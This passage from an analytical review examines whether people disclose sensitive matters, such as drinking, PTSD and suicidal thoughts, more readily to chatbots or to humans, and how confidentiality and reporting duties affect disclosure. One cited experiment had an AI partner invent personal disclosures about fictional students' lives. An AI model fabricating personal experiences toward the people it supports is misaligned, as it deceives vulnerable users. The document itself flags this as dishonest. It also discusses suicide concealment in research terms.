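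Schuetzler and colleagues conclude that better conversation makes people more careful about their image. The figures only partly support this. Students reported about as many drunken days to the relevant chatbot as on the form, so the unusual result is the high figure for the generic chatbot. Its empty replies may have led some students to take it less seriously and exaggerate. Nobody knows how much they really drank. The effect also came mostly from the chatbots without a face. In the paper's statistical model, relevant small talk lowered the standardised drinking score by 0.79 without a face and by 0.24 with one, though this difference wasn't statistically significant.

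The chatbot matched what students typed to prepared replies. Current chatbots give relevant replies to almost anything, so if relevance does make people hide things, the effect could be larger now. The effect may also depend on how long people have used the machine. Gratch and colleagues mention a study by Vardoulakis in which social desirability affected people's answers to a virtual human more over time, but affected their answers to a text-based system less.

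### When sympathy might help

A human-like interviewer may also get people to say more, at least about distress. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) tried a virtual interviewer with members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. US service members answer an official health questionnaire after a deployment, and their answers go on their military record. Three of the questions cover symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD): nightmares or unwanted memories, avoiding reminders, and being constantly on guard.

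The analysis covers 24 people who each answered these questions three times. They reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official questionnaire, 0.33 on an anonymised computer form and 0.79 when the virtual interviewer worked the questions into a conversation. The anonymised form drew out only slightly more symptoms than the official one, so removing the threat to their careers apparently wasn't enough to get people to disclose much more. Lucas and colleagues think the interviewer did better because it built rapport by nodding, sympathising and asking people to say more. Privacy is an unlikely explanation, since the conversation left a video of the person's face and the form didn't.

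But the questions weren't the same. Those on the forms were about an experience so "frightening, horrible, or upsetting" that it had caused symptoms in the past month. The interviewer asked more gently about any bad dreams or times when the person had felt jumpy. Many people could say yes to that without having PTSD.

A second study used the same wording on the form as in the interview, and the difference shrank. The 126 current and former service members who completed both reported an average of 1.05 symptoms on the form and 1.21 in the interview, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Among those with milder symptoms on a separate PTSD checklist, the average rose from 0.17 on the form to 0.53 in the interview. Among the rest, it barely changed, from 1.95 to 1.92.

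Lucas and colleagues suggest that the interviewer may detect people who hide their symptoms on forms. That is possible, but people who had reported almost nothing on the form could hardly report less in the interview. Everyone also did the form first, so some may have remembered more by the time of the interview. And the form required a yes or a no, while the interviewer invited people to talk, and coders then decided whether they had described a symptom.

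The evidence that rapport helps people disclose is therefore weaker than the evidence that a live human listener discourages disclosure. Both could still be true if people want sympathy when they talk about nightmares, as they may with domestic violence, but not when they talk about heavy drinking.

### From answers to conversation

The evidence so far comes mainly from people answering set questions. In a conversation, people are freer to choose what to bring up and how much to reveal. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined studies that compared a human partner with an artificial one, such as a chatbot or robot, that did the same job equally well. Nine of the studies measured self-disclosure, with 21 results between them. On average, people disclosed 0.025 standard deviations more to the artificial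 partner, which is practically nothing (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.21). In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 11 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

This seems to contradict the survey experiments, but the two can be compared by putting them on the same scale. The typical difference in drug reports, such as 10% to an interviewer and 13% on a computer, gives an odds ratio of about 1.34. A common formula converts an odds ratio into a difference in standard deviations:

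difference ≈ ln(odds ratio) × √3 ÷ π ≈ 0.16

The disclosure advantage machines usually have in surveys falls inside the confidence interval, so they could have an equally large advantage in conversation that these nine studies might not have detected. The studies do make it unlikely that people generally tell machines much more, or much less, than they tell other people.

The average could also hide opposite effects for different topics. Zhou and colleagues didn't look for these because the disclosure results didn't differ significantly across studies. But a significance test on only nine studies can easily miss real differences, and they estimated that about 45% of the variation was due to real differences rather than chance. The reviewed studies date from 2003 to 2024, so most involved machines far less capable than today's chatbots.

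Much like the experiment with Ellie, a study by Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, separated what participants believed about their partner from what the partner actually was. German students exchanged written answers to personal questions with an unseen partner, whose answers came either from other students or from PaLM 2, a Google language model that was out of date by the time the paper appeared. The researchers told some participants that the partner was human and others that it was an AI.

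Among the 334 people in this comparison, the label made no difference to the level of self-disclosure in their writing. But they wrote slightly less when they thought the partner was an AI (an average of 182 words, compared with 198), and they felt less close to it.

However, the researchers measured self-disclosure by counting words about oneself, emotions and social life, so the sentence "I love my family" would score very highly even though it reveals nothing private. The topics included a treasured memory and what people value in a friendship. The study also excluded anyone with mental health problems, who might have had more to hide.

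The partner's openness seemed to matter a little. When all the students believed their partner was human, those who received the AI's answers disclosed slightly more than those who received a real student's. The AI's answers contained more self-disclosure, which fits the idea that people disclose more to someone who has disclosed to them, although the correlation was weak (0.18). However, the AI made up its disclosures about the lives of fictional students, which a support chatbot could not honestly do.

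Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, found that people disclosed more to a chatbot presented as human. Each participant chatted with two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a research assistant named Sam. People wrote more to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, but they expressed stronger emotions to D12 and found it friendlier.

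*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the study had only 22 participants, and that most of them suspected both partners were chatbots. So they probably weren't responding to a belief that a person was listening. They may have thought it polite to write more to something with a human name, or guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The topics were also fairly neutral, such as work and personal goals.

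### What could explain the different results?

The listener's effect probably depends a good deal on the topic. The listener affected what students reported about drinking but not about vegetables, and most people have no strong reason to hide their career goals.

A large Dutch study seems to suggest the opposite. For *LLMs for health* (2026), Beets, Jansen and colleagues asked 1,388 adults in September 2025 to imagine having a health condition, such as anaemia or an eating disorder, and using an AI chatbot to ask questions about it or summarise a letter. People were no more or less willing to share personal information when the condition was sensitive, with an average willingness of 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. They were slightly less inclined to use a chatbot at all for the sensitive conditions (2.75 compared with 2.83). Their willingness depended more on the benefits and risks they saw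 in chatbots.

But this study had no human listener for comparison, so it doesn't measure the disclosure advantage. Someone might be reluctant to tell a chatbot about an eating disorder and even more reluctant to tell a colleague. In the example scenarios, the person had also just seen a doctor or psychologist about the condition, so a professional already knew. One of the ratings was how likely people were to share their "medical data", which sounds more like handing over a file than confiding in someone.

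What people expect to share can also differ from what they do share, and even studies of real conversations measure disclosure in different ways. Someone might write three paragraphs about a new job to a listener they believe is human, and one sentence about wanting to die to a chatbot. A word count would show more disclosure to the supposed human, while a survey about suicidal thoughts would show more to the chatbot. The studies that found no difference, or more disclosure to a supposed human, mostly measured how much people said about themselves, whereas the survey experiments counted admissions of particular things.

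The stakes are also low in a laboratory. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) analysed conversations that users of companion chatbots had donated, and found suicidal thoughts, trauma and self-hatred among the topics. Neither Kleinert and colleagues nor Warren-Smith and colleagues tried to elicit such disclosures. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites controlled comparisons in which people chose similar topics whether they were talking to a person, a robot or a voice assistant. If people discuss the same safe subjects with every listener, an experiment is unlikely to show which listener they would trust with a secret.

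Who the human listener is probably matters even more. In these experiments it is usually a stranger whom the participant will never meet again and often can't see. A stranger won't tell the participant's mother or worry about them for years, so telling a stranger may feel little riskier than telling a machine. Outside the laboratory, people with suicidal thoughts may be choosing between a chatbot and someone they know, such as a partner or a doctor. The machine's advantage could be much larger in that case, or smaller for people who have a friend they trust. None of these experiments compared a chatbot with a friend.

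People outside the laboratory also choose whom to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) asked participants whether they would rather talk to a chatbot or a person, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. They shared an emotional experience in a five-minute text chat. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o in one study and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in another. The AI gave better support only to people who had chosen it. Disclosure may work in a similar way. If some people find it easier to talk to a machine and others would much rather have a person, the average effect across both groups could be near zero even though the listener matters a lot to each of them.

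## What happens when an answer can be traced or acted on?

People tend to say less when they expect someone to act on the answer. Soldiers hide suicidal thoughts from army doctors, patients hide them from therapists, and people with violent partners sometimes ask nobody for help, because they think they could lose their career, freedom or children. Having their name on an answer also seems to make people more guarded, but the evidence for this is less consistent.

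Four things can make a person hold back. Being identified means someone can link the answer to the person. Being overheard means a bystander, such as a parent or classmate, learns it too. Being judged means the listener thinks less of the person. Being acted upon means someone takes a step the person didn't ask for, such as calling the police. A teenager whose psychiatrist asks about suicidal thoughts while her mother sits beside her faces all four, so if she stayed silent, we couldn't tell which one mattered.

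### Soldiers on and off the record

Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* describes how Warner and colleagues asked 2,500 members of a US brigade about to leave Iraq to fill in an anonymous form as well as the official health questionnaire that goes on their record. The anonymous form had the same questions about depression, PTSD and suicidal thoughts, and 1,712 soldiers completed it.

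| Reported by soldiers | On the official form | Anonymously | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of depression or PTSD | 4.2% | 12.1% | 2.9 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.2% | 4.7% | 3.9 |
| Worry about conflict with a spouse or family | 5.4% | 8.6% | 1.6 |

If the figures are comparable, about three in four soldiers who would admit suicidal thoughts anonymously did not report them on the official form. That difference is far larger than the typical 30% for drug use. But soldiers chose whether to fill in the anonymous form, and those with problems may have been more willing to do so.

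Unlike the anonymous form, the official one carried the soldier's name and was followed by an examination by a clinician. Soldiers worried about their careers and about what their superiors and comrades would think. According to Elspeth Cameron Ritchie, a former Army psychiatrist, many also believed that reporting symptoms would delay their flight home, although this was never official policy. The study therefore measured the combined effect of being identified, being judged and having one's answers acted on.

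Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, came much closer to isolating the effect of identification. In early 2009, they handed out two versions of a questionnaire alternately at British bases in Iraq, 315 anonymous and 296 with spaces for a name, address and service number. Everyone was promised that commanders wouldn't see individual answers and that nobody would be referred for care, and everyone sealed their answers in an envelope.

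Probable PTSD was more common on the anonymous version (4.8%, compared with 1.7%). Symptoms of common mental disorders were also somewhat more common (22.9%, compared with 18.1%), but that difference could be due to chance. Fear and colleagues find it puzzling that names affected one condition and not the other, and suggest that soldiers may see PTSD as a greater sign of weakness. But the effect of names may not have differed between the two conditions. The confidence interval for common disorders runs from slightly lower odds of reporting them anonymously to twice the odds, and the PTSD result depends on 15 people in one group and five in the other.

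The questionnaire also covered reasons for avoiding mental health care. Among people who answered without giving their names, 46.6% agreed that they would be seen as weak, compared with 34.2% of those who gave their names. The gap for embarrassment was similar. But almost the same share of each group said that getting care would harm their career (41.8% and 41.1%). People who gave their names seem to have hidden feelings they were ashamed of more than practical worries. So being identified may matter even when nothing will happen as a result, because it exposes people to judgement. This is tentative, since the groups clearly differed on only three of the 11 statements and the analysis did not adjust for testing so many.

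### More privacy without more disclosure

A randomised trial with American veterans found no such pattern (Murdoch, Simon and colleagues, 2014, *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*). The researchers posted a questionnaire to 324 men who had served at the time of the 1990–91 Gulf War and had applied for PTSD disability benefits. One group's questionnaire had an identifying code on the front. A second group had the code only on the return envelope, which staff separated from the questionnaire on arrival. The third group returned the questionnaire in an unmarked envelope and sent a separate postcard to show that they had replied. The researchers expected each step towards anonymity to increase disclosure.

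| Reported by veterans | Code on questionnaire | Code on envelope | Separate postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse, ever | 14.8% | 33.3% | 13.6% |
| Physical abuse in childhood | 57.4% | 59.4% | 75.8% |
| Signs of PTSD | 85.2% | 77.1% | 75.8% |
| Signs of depression | 50.8% | 47.8% | 35.4% |

Only the difference for sexual abuse was statistically significant, and the highest figure came from the group with the middle level of privacy. Only 196 men replied, and Murdoch and colleagues suspect that each arrangement attracted different people. In the envelope group, 65% had visited a Veterans Affairs clinic for mental health care in the past year, compared with 33% in the postcard group. The postcard group's lower rate of depression may simply mean that fewer depressed men answered.

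The men may also have had a reason to report symptoms under their own names. They had all applied for benefits for PTSD, and the letter came from a Veterans Affairs hospital. In Mombasa, people seem to have exaggerated to a counsellor to get into a study. A similar motive could explain why the least private group of veterans reported the most PTSD. However, most of the veterans were already receiving benefits, and with only 60 to 70 men in each group, the difference may be due to chance.

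One answer, whether a man was receiving disability benefits, could be checked against records, and privacy did not make it more accurate. Many men who were receiving benefits said they weren't. The share reporting benefits was about 15 percentage points too low in the group with a code on the questionnaire and 21 points too low in the postcard group.

### Someone else in the room

*An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting* found low disclosure among Minnesota pupils who sat close together at computers, where classmates could have seen their answers. This is the best evidence here on the effect of being overheard or seen. Bystanders seem to matter even when they have no official power, since a classmate can't send anyone to hospital. But classmates can still think badly of someone or spread the story, so the study doesn't separate the effect of being overheard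 or seen from that of being judged. If pupils chose their own seats, those who sat close together may also have been different to begin with.

Parents are a more serious kind of bystander. *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* (Fox, Bettis and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 who had received mental health treatment and had hurt themselves or thought about suicide. About 60% said they had kept something from a paediatrician because they didn't want to say it in front of a parent. About 15% gave this reason for holding back from a therapist. Parents are often present at check-ups, so a doctor can deal with this part of the problem by seeing the teenager alone.

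### Afraid of what comes next

*The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015) is the best attempt to isolate people's fear that their answers will be acted on. It studied 789 members of the US National Guard, who each completed two measures of current suicidal thoughts. They knew that their answers to one could lead to a referral to on-site military mental health professionals, and that those professionals would not see their answers to the other. On the measure that could lead to a referral, 6.0% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 9.4% on the one the professionals would not see.

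The paper's percentages imply that about 29 people reported suicidal thoughts both times, about 46 only when no referral could follow, and about 18 only when one could. Fear of a referral might explain the 46 but not the 18. Some of the 18 may have wanted a referral, and others may have answered inconsistently, since the researchers used two different measures in a fixed order. If inconsistency was equally common in both directions, fear of a referral kept fewer than 30 people from reporting suicidal thoughts, which is still a large share of those who had them.

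People also tell more to a human listener who has less power over them. *Who are the patients who deny suicidal intent?* (Bloch-Elkouby, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues, 2023) compared what 780 psychiatric outpatients in New York told a clinician with what they told a research assistant, typically a psychology student in their early twenties, up to two weeks later. Patients reported suicidal intent to the assistant in 10.4% of cases and to the clinician in 5.6%. Neither conversation was anonymous or with a machine, so something else must explain the difference.

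Fear of hospital could plausibly explain the difference, but so could the wording. The assistants asked whether patients had had suicidal thoughts "and had some intentions of acting on them". The clinicians recorded whether the patient intended to end their life at some point. Someone who had partly intended to act on such thoughts last week could honestly give different answers. Patients may also have felt less judged by a student, or their thoughts may have changed between the two meetings.

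Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* mentions a study with the same problem and a more dramatic result. Nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them by telephone less than 24 hours later. The call added a human listener and perhaps the prospect of intervention, but the thoughts could also have passed by then.

People who deny suicidal thoughts aren't always concealing them. *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* reports interviews with people who had attempted suicide within 60 days of reporting no suicidal thoughts at a health care visit. According to NEJM Clinician, some of the 26 people interviewed began having the thoughts after the visit, under the influence of alcohol or drugs. Others had feared that the clinician would overreact, for example by immediately suggesting hospitalization.

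Patients who admit to hiding suicidal thoughts often say they feared what would happen if they disclosed them. For *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018), 66 psychotherapy clients explained in short essays why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being sent to hospital against their will, and some thought that even mild suicidal thoughts would lead to this. Shame and embarrassment mattered less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or controlled.

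These explanations may be incomplete, since people probably find it easier to write that they were afraid of hospital than that they were ashamed. The sample was also small, and Blanchard notes in a related dissertation that it included too few men and members of minorities.

A much larger study points more towards feelings as the reason for concealment. In *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 6,770 people in 12 countries who had ever had suicidal thoughts whether they had hidden them from a clinician. The share who said yes ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States. The most common reason, given by 35.6%, was what the researchers call "negative internal experiences", which presumably includes shame. Part of the difference between countries may come from how often people see a clinician, since those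 who never do have no opportunity to conceal their thoughts from one.

Shame and fear of consequences are hard to separate because the same listener usually causes both. In *They’ll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, clinicians who treat service members and veterans blamed both for their clients' silence. The experiment with Ellie better isolated fear of judgement, since neither version of the story involved a threat of intervention. But it measured that fear in a mostly ordinary interview, not in people deciding whether to mention suicide.

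Some people hide their suicidal thoughts because they correctly understand what would happen if they disclosed them. In Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025), the social worker Stacey Freedenthal writes that some suicidal people keep their plans secret because they don't want anyone to stop them. Explaining when hospitalization is necessary might reassure someone with mild suicidal thoughts, but it wouldn't persuade these people to disclose their plans. Freedenthal expects that far fewer suicidal people would confide in ChatGPT if it began notifying others.

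### What teenagers expect their parents to hear

Teenagers have another reason to keep quiet, which is that a doctor or therapist may tell their parents. In the survey by Fox and colleagues, this concern was the most common reason for not being honest with both therapists and paediatricians. Fear of hospital ranked second with therapists and fourth with paediatricians, while shame ranked fourth with therapists and fifth with paediatricians.

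Promising confidentiality makes people somewhat more willing to disclose. In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), researchers randomly assigned 562 students at three Californian high schools to listen to one of three recordings of a doctor's visit. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one, promised confidentiality with exceptions in another, and didn't mention it in the third. Among students who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to talk to this doctor about sensitive subjects such as sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard neither.

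The exceptions made students less willing to return. 72% said they would see the doctor again after the unconditional promise, compared with 62% after the conditional one and 53% after hearing nothing about confidentiality. Stating the limits may therefore be better than silence, although the difference between 62% and 53% could be due to chance. The students were also only imagining themselves as patients, and what they would tell a real doctor might be different.

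*Truth and consequences* (Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues, 2003), cited by Fox and colleagues, examined actual disclosures. Adolescents were 7% less likely to disclose suicidal thoughts when their consent form warned that staff might have to tell parents or other professionals. The effect was very large if that means seven percentage points, since only about 12% of adolescents report such thoughts, but small if it means a relative fall of 7%.

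How a therapist tells a teenager's parents may matter as much as whether the parents find out. Fox and colleagues asked teenagers about times when a therapist had told a parent about their self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Teenagers whose therapists had only ever told parents without permission, or had forced them to tell, were the most likely to hide things or lie afterwards. Many whose therapists had asked permission or helped them tell said this had made them more open in therapy.

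That comparison probably exaggerates the harm from acting without permission. Therapists may be most likely to override a teenager when the danger is greatest or the teenager is already refusing to cooperate, and such a teenager might have said little afterwards anyway. Just 64 teenagers had experienced only forced disclosure, and they described events from memory.

The people who stay away may also be those who most need help. According to NEJM Clinician, a national American study found higher rates of depressive symptoms, suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts among boys who said worries about confidentiality had kept them from seeking health care.

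### When the law requires a report

Mandatory reporting seems to have stopped one kind of disclosure in Maryland. The Los Angeles Times' *Effectiveness of Making Therapists Report All Child Abuse Questioned* describes research by Fred Berlin on adults in treatment who had sexually abused children. An average of 21 patients a year disclosed abuse they had committed while in treatment. After the state began requiring therapists to report such disclosures in 1988, the number fell to zero.

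This is unusually good evidence about the effect of acting on what people disclose, because patients were already giving their names and risking the therapist's disapproval before the law changed. The new law required the therapist to report them. There was no comparison group, and some patients may have avoided treatment altogether instead of keeping quiet in it, but it is hard to think of another reason for so complete a fall. However, these patients were risking prosecution for a serious crime, so the effect on people who fear a hospital stay is probably smaller.

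Mandatory reporting can also make the people it is meant to protect less willing to ask for help. In *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues (2019) analysed answers from 2,462 adults waiting to chat with an adviser at the US National Domestic Violence Hotline in 2015. They found that 35% had at some time not asked someone for help because they feared that the person would have to report what they said. Their fears included a partner coming back from jail angrier and the authorities taking their children. The analysis left out survivors under 18, for whom the figure was 48%, according to *Domestic violence survivors say mandatory reporting laws made their lives worse* (2017), a Youth Today opinion piece about the same survey.

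About 15% of the adults had asked for help and been warned that the other person would have to make a report. Of those, 61% changed what they said. A third of the people who changed it left things out or misrepresented what had happened, and 23% stopped seeking help, either from that person or from everyone. Only 2.5% decided to tell everything so that a report would follow.

Among those whose disclosures were reported, 51% said the report had made their situation much worse, and 2% said much better. These figures almost certainly make reporting look worse than it is, because someone whose partner left for good after a report would have little reason to contact a hotline. Only about 40% of the people invited to take the survey agreed. The question about not seeking help named fear of a report as the reason, so the answers can't show how many people would otherwise have asked for help. Lippy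 and colleagues also say that they have seen and experienced harm from state intervention in domestic violence.

The fear also applied to friends and relatives, whom 29% of survivors mentioned when they named the people they had avoided. In 18 states and Puerto Rico, every adult has to report suspected child abuse. Elsewhere, many of these friends probably had no duty to report, so people may keep quiet because of a rule that doesn't apply to the person they would have told.

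Survivors may support mandatory reporting and still avoid services that would report them. In an earlier study that Lippy and colleagues cite, few survivors opposed mandatory reporting outright, but nearly two in five said they would have been less likely to go to a domestic violence shelter if they had known it would report them.

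## Why do people tell AI about suicidal thoughts?

The most common reason people with serious mental health problems give for confiding in a chatbot is that they don't want to burden anyone. Many also expect others to judge them, and some fear what a doctor or therapist would do. Cost and waiting times matter too, but most of the chatbot users in the most detailed survey were already getting professional care.

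### How many people do it?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) multiplied this by the 900 million users that ChatGPT cites and got about 1.35 million people a week. The percentage was ten months old by then, and OpenAI had warned that it could change materially as its methods improved and its users' behaviour changed.

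The estimate depends on OpenAI's own system for detecting such conversations. The system's precision is the share of flagged conversations that are real cases, and its recall is the share of real cases that it flags. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives, which lower its precision, to get useful recall, as with a medical test for a rare disease.

Suppose 1,500 out of a million users show signs of suicidal planning. A system that finds 90% of them, and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else, would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. More than 40% of the flagged users would be false alarms, and counting everyone flagged would put the share at 0.23% instead of 0.15%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the real error rates, so the true number could be well above or below 1.35 million.

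The system could also miss people who don't speak openly about themselves. According to *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, by Campbell, Babb and colleagues, adolescents often invent a friend with a problem when they want advice. A girl who asks what to do about a suicidal friend may be asking about herself or about a real friend.

Even a perfect count wouldn't show how many of these users had kept their thoughts from everyone else. A fall in the number could mean that fewer users were suicidal, that more had learned to avoid certain words, or that OpenAI had changed its definitions.

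### Telling only the machine

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR reports that her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know how serious her condition was. Months later, her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop. Rottenberg had told a therapist character called Harry that she was having suicidal thoughts.

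She had plenty of access to help. She was living with her parents, who had found her a therapist and doctors, and her father is a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself. Her mother, Laura Reiley, thinks she was deeply ashamed of falling apart after being so successful. According to WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple*, the prompt she used to create Harry told ChatGPT to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals. ChatGPT suggested a therapist and a crisis line anyway, but it is unclear whether she contacted the line.

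Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have revealed more to the people around her and might still be alive. That is possible, but nobody can know. Soldiers and therapy patients hid suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed, so she might have told no one. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the conversations for NPR, thinks ChatGPT should have explored why Reiley's daughter didn't want to talk to her therapist or anyone else.

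### What users give as their reasons

The fullest answer comes from Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*. They began with 3.3 million posts from 33 Reddit communities, written between January 2023 and January 2026. Software compared the sentences in each post with two sets of example sentences, one about using AI and one about severe distress or suicide risk, and kept the 2,008 posts that were similar enough to both.

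The researchers developed their categories from 230 of these posts. Some posters found other people judgemental or frightening, or didn't want to worry them. Others couldn't afford care or couldn't get it when they needed it, and some distrusted doctors and hospitals. The coders often disagreed about how to label a passage. Their agreement score for the detailed categories was 0.48, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The posts also came partly from communities devoted to AI therapy and AI partners. These posts are a good source of possible reasons but can't show how common each one is.

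The team then turned the categories into a survey of 202 American adults, recruited through the research platform Prolific. All had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had recently had mental health problems. In that year, 51.5% had wished they were dead or thought about killing themselves, and 71.3% were currently in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. Respondents could choose as many reasons as they liked.

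| Reason for using AI for emotional support | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Didn't want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Worried about judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had no one they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Couldn't afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Couldn't get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Didn't think the problem was serious enough for a professional | 27.7% |
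| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

The first and third rows imply that at least 22% of participants wanted to avoid burdening someone but did not say they had no one to trust. One participant in therapy used AI to calm down from panic attacks so as not to burden others. Another expected that people would want something useful in return for their support.

When participants named their single most important reason, 49.0% chose one that Varadarajan and colleagues classed as interpersonal, and 18.8% chose cost or delay. This makes access look less important than it probably is, because the list had four interpersonal reasons and only two about access. Each interpersonal reason got about 12% on average, and each access reason about 9%. One of the interpersonal reasons, that nobody they trusted was available at that moment, is arguably about access too. The gap between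 burden and cost in the table is more convincing, although people already in treatment are less likely than others to say they can't afford it.

The survey also asked why people used AI for emotional support in general, not why they told it about suicidal thoughts. Someone might talk to a chatbot about her divorce to avoid burdening her friends, but tell it about suicidal thoughts because she is afraid of going to hospital.

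### The cost of worrying someone

People may hide suicidal thoughts to avoid burdening the listener. This differs from the fear of being identified, overheard or judged, or of someone acting on what they say, because they are trying to protect the listener, not themselves. Survey and laboratory experiments can hardly detect this motive, since few people would lie to spare a stranger's feelings.

The fear of being a burden may be strongest in the people in most danger. According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, which Varadarajan and colleagues describe, people are more likely to want to die if they believe others would be better off without them. Someone who believes this has a reason not to ask those people for help. But the survey didn't measure this belief, and plenty of people who aren't suicidal also dislike worrying their families.

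People may also overestimate the burden they would be to others. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments by Zhao and Epley in which people underestimated how willing others would be to help them and overestimated how inconvenient others would find it. Someone who always goes to a chatbot has fewer chances to discover this. But the experiments weren't about suicidal crises, and some people are right to expect a bad reaction.

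The fear of telling professionals can be just as concrete. One participant, who was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, said nobody would look after him if the participant went into hospital. Neither a promise of confidentiality nor a kinder therapist would solve this problem, because the participant feared hospital admission itself.

Many users seem to think a chatbot will keep their secrets. Almost half of the participants (47.5%) said one had promised them confidentiality, and 70% of those people thought it should. Yet participants also rated openness about the limits of privacy as very important (4.34 out of 5 on average). Only honesty about the chatbot's uncertainty and limitations scored higher (4.46), and emotional warmth came last of seven qualities (3.99). A chatbot can't promise confidentiality and also be honest about privacy unless the company behind it keeps every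 conversation confidential.

### When nobody is available

Access mattered more in a smaller study of people in crisis. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (*Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. They recruited participants through the nonprofit Mental Health America in May and June 2025 and asked each person to describe one memorable occasion. They also interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates.

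Of the 53 respondents, 32% said they couldn't reach a professional or a friend at the time, 33% feared judgement and 26% didn't want to be a burden. The difference between 33% and 26% is about four people, so the order of these reasons means little. The percentages are lower than in the larger survey partly because people had to think of their own reasons, and far more people will tick "I did not want to burden or worry another person" on a list than will bring it up themselves.

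The group was also poorer, with about a third living on household incomes below $30,000. But some of the people who couldn't reach anyone had a regular therapist. One clinician pointed out that crises happen outside office hours, and Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m. For these people, the lack of access and the fear of being a burden may be hard to separate, because reaching a friend at that hour can mean being willing to wake them.

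Sometimes the person people would normally have told was the cause of the crisis. Trouble in a relationship, such as a death, an affair or a family argument, set off 40% of the crises. One respondent wrote that their boyfriend was their only support and also the person they were having problems with. Another respondent was distressed about being LGBTQ+ but hadn't come out to family or friends and lived in a homophobic area.

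Only four of the 53 participants described being actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot, so the study is better evidence about people who feel overwhelmed than about people who want to die. The study also drew on visitors to a mental health website, who may be more likely than most people to seek help.

After the conversation, 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. None reported contacting a helpline, although some chatbots kept recommending one. More than half had never tried a helpline in any crisis. One respondent became frustrated because the chatbot mostly repeated that advice, and eventually went to sleep. The study had no comparison group, so some of these people might have done the same things without a chatbot.

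### Which reply do people want?

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked their 202 participants to imagine someone telling a chatbot that they were thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wanted to do it. Participants then ranked six possible chatbot replies from most to least appropriate. The researchers compared two groups of replies.

| Resources or handoff | Engagement |
|---|---|
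| Show standard crisis resources immediately | Ask a few questions about safety and context, then give tailored resources |
| Acknowledge the person, then show standard crisis resources | Ask what help the person wants and keep talking while offering options |
| Connect the person to a human immediately | Keep talking, and give resources only on request or if immediate danger becomes clear |

Participants' top choice overall was to acknowledge the person and then show crisis resources, which ranked above showing the resources immediately. They disagreed most about connecting the person to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

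To see whether people at higher risk wanted something different, the researchers calculated a score for each participant:

score = average rank of the engagement replies − average rank of the resource-or-handoff replies

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive score means the person preferred resources or a handoff. Ranking all three of those replies at the top gives a score of 5 − 2 = +3, and ranking them all at the bottom gives −3. The ranks always add up to 21, so the average rank of each kind of reply can be calculated from a group's score.

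| Participants | Score | Average rank, resources or handoff | Average rank, engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 | 2.85 | 4.15 |
| Suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 | 3.23 | 3.77 |
| Two or more risk markers | +0.07 | 3.47 | 3.54 |

People who hadn't recently been suicidal clearly favoured resources or a handoff, while those with two or more signs of risk had almost no preference on average. That near-zero average doesn't mean this group opposed intervention, though it could hide strong opinions on both sides.

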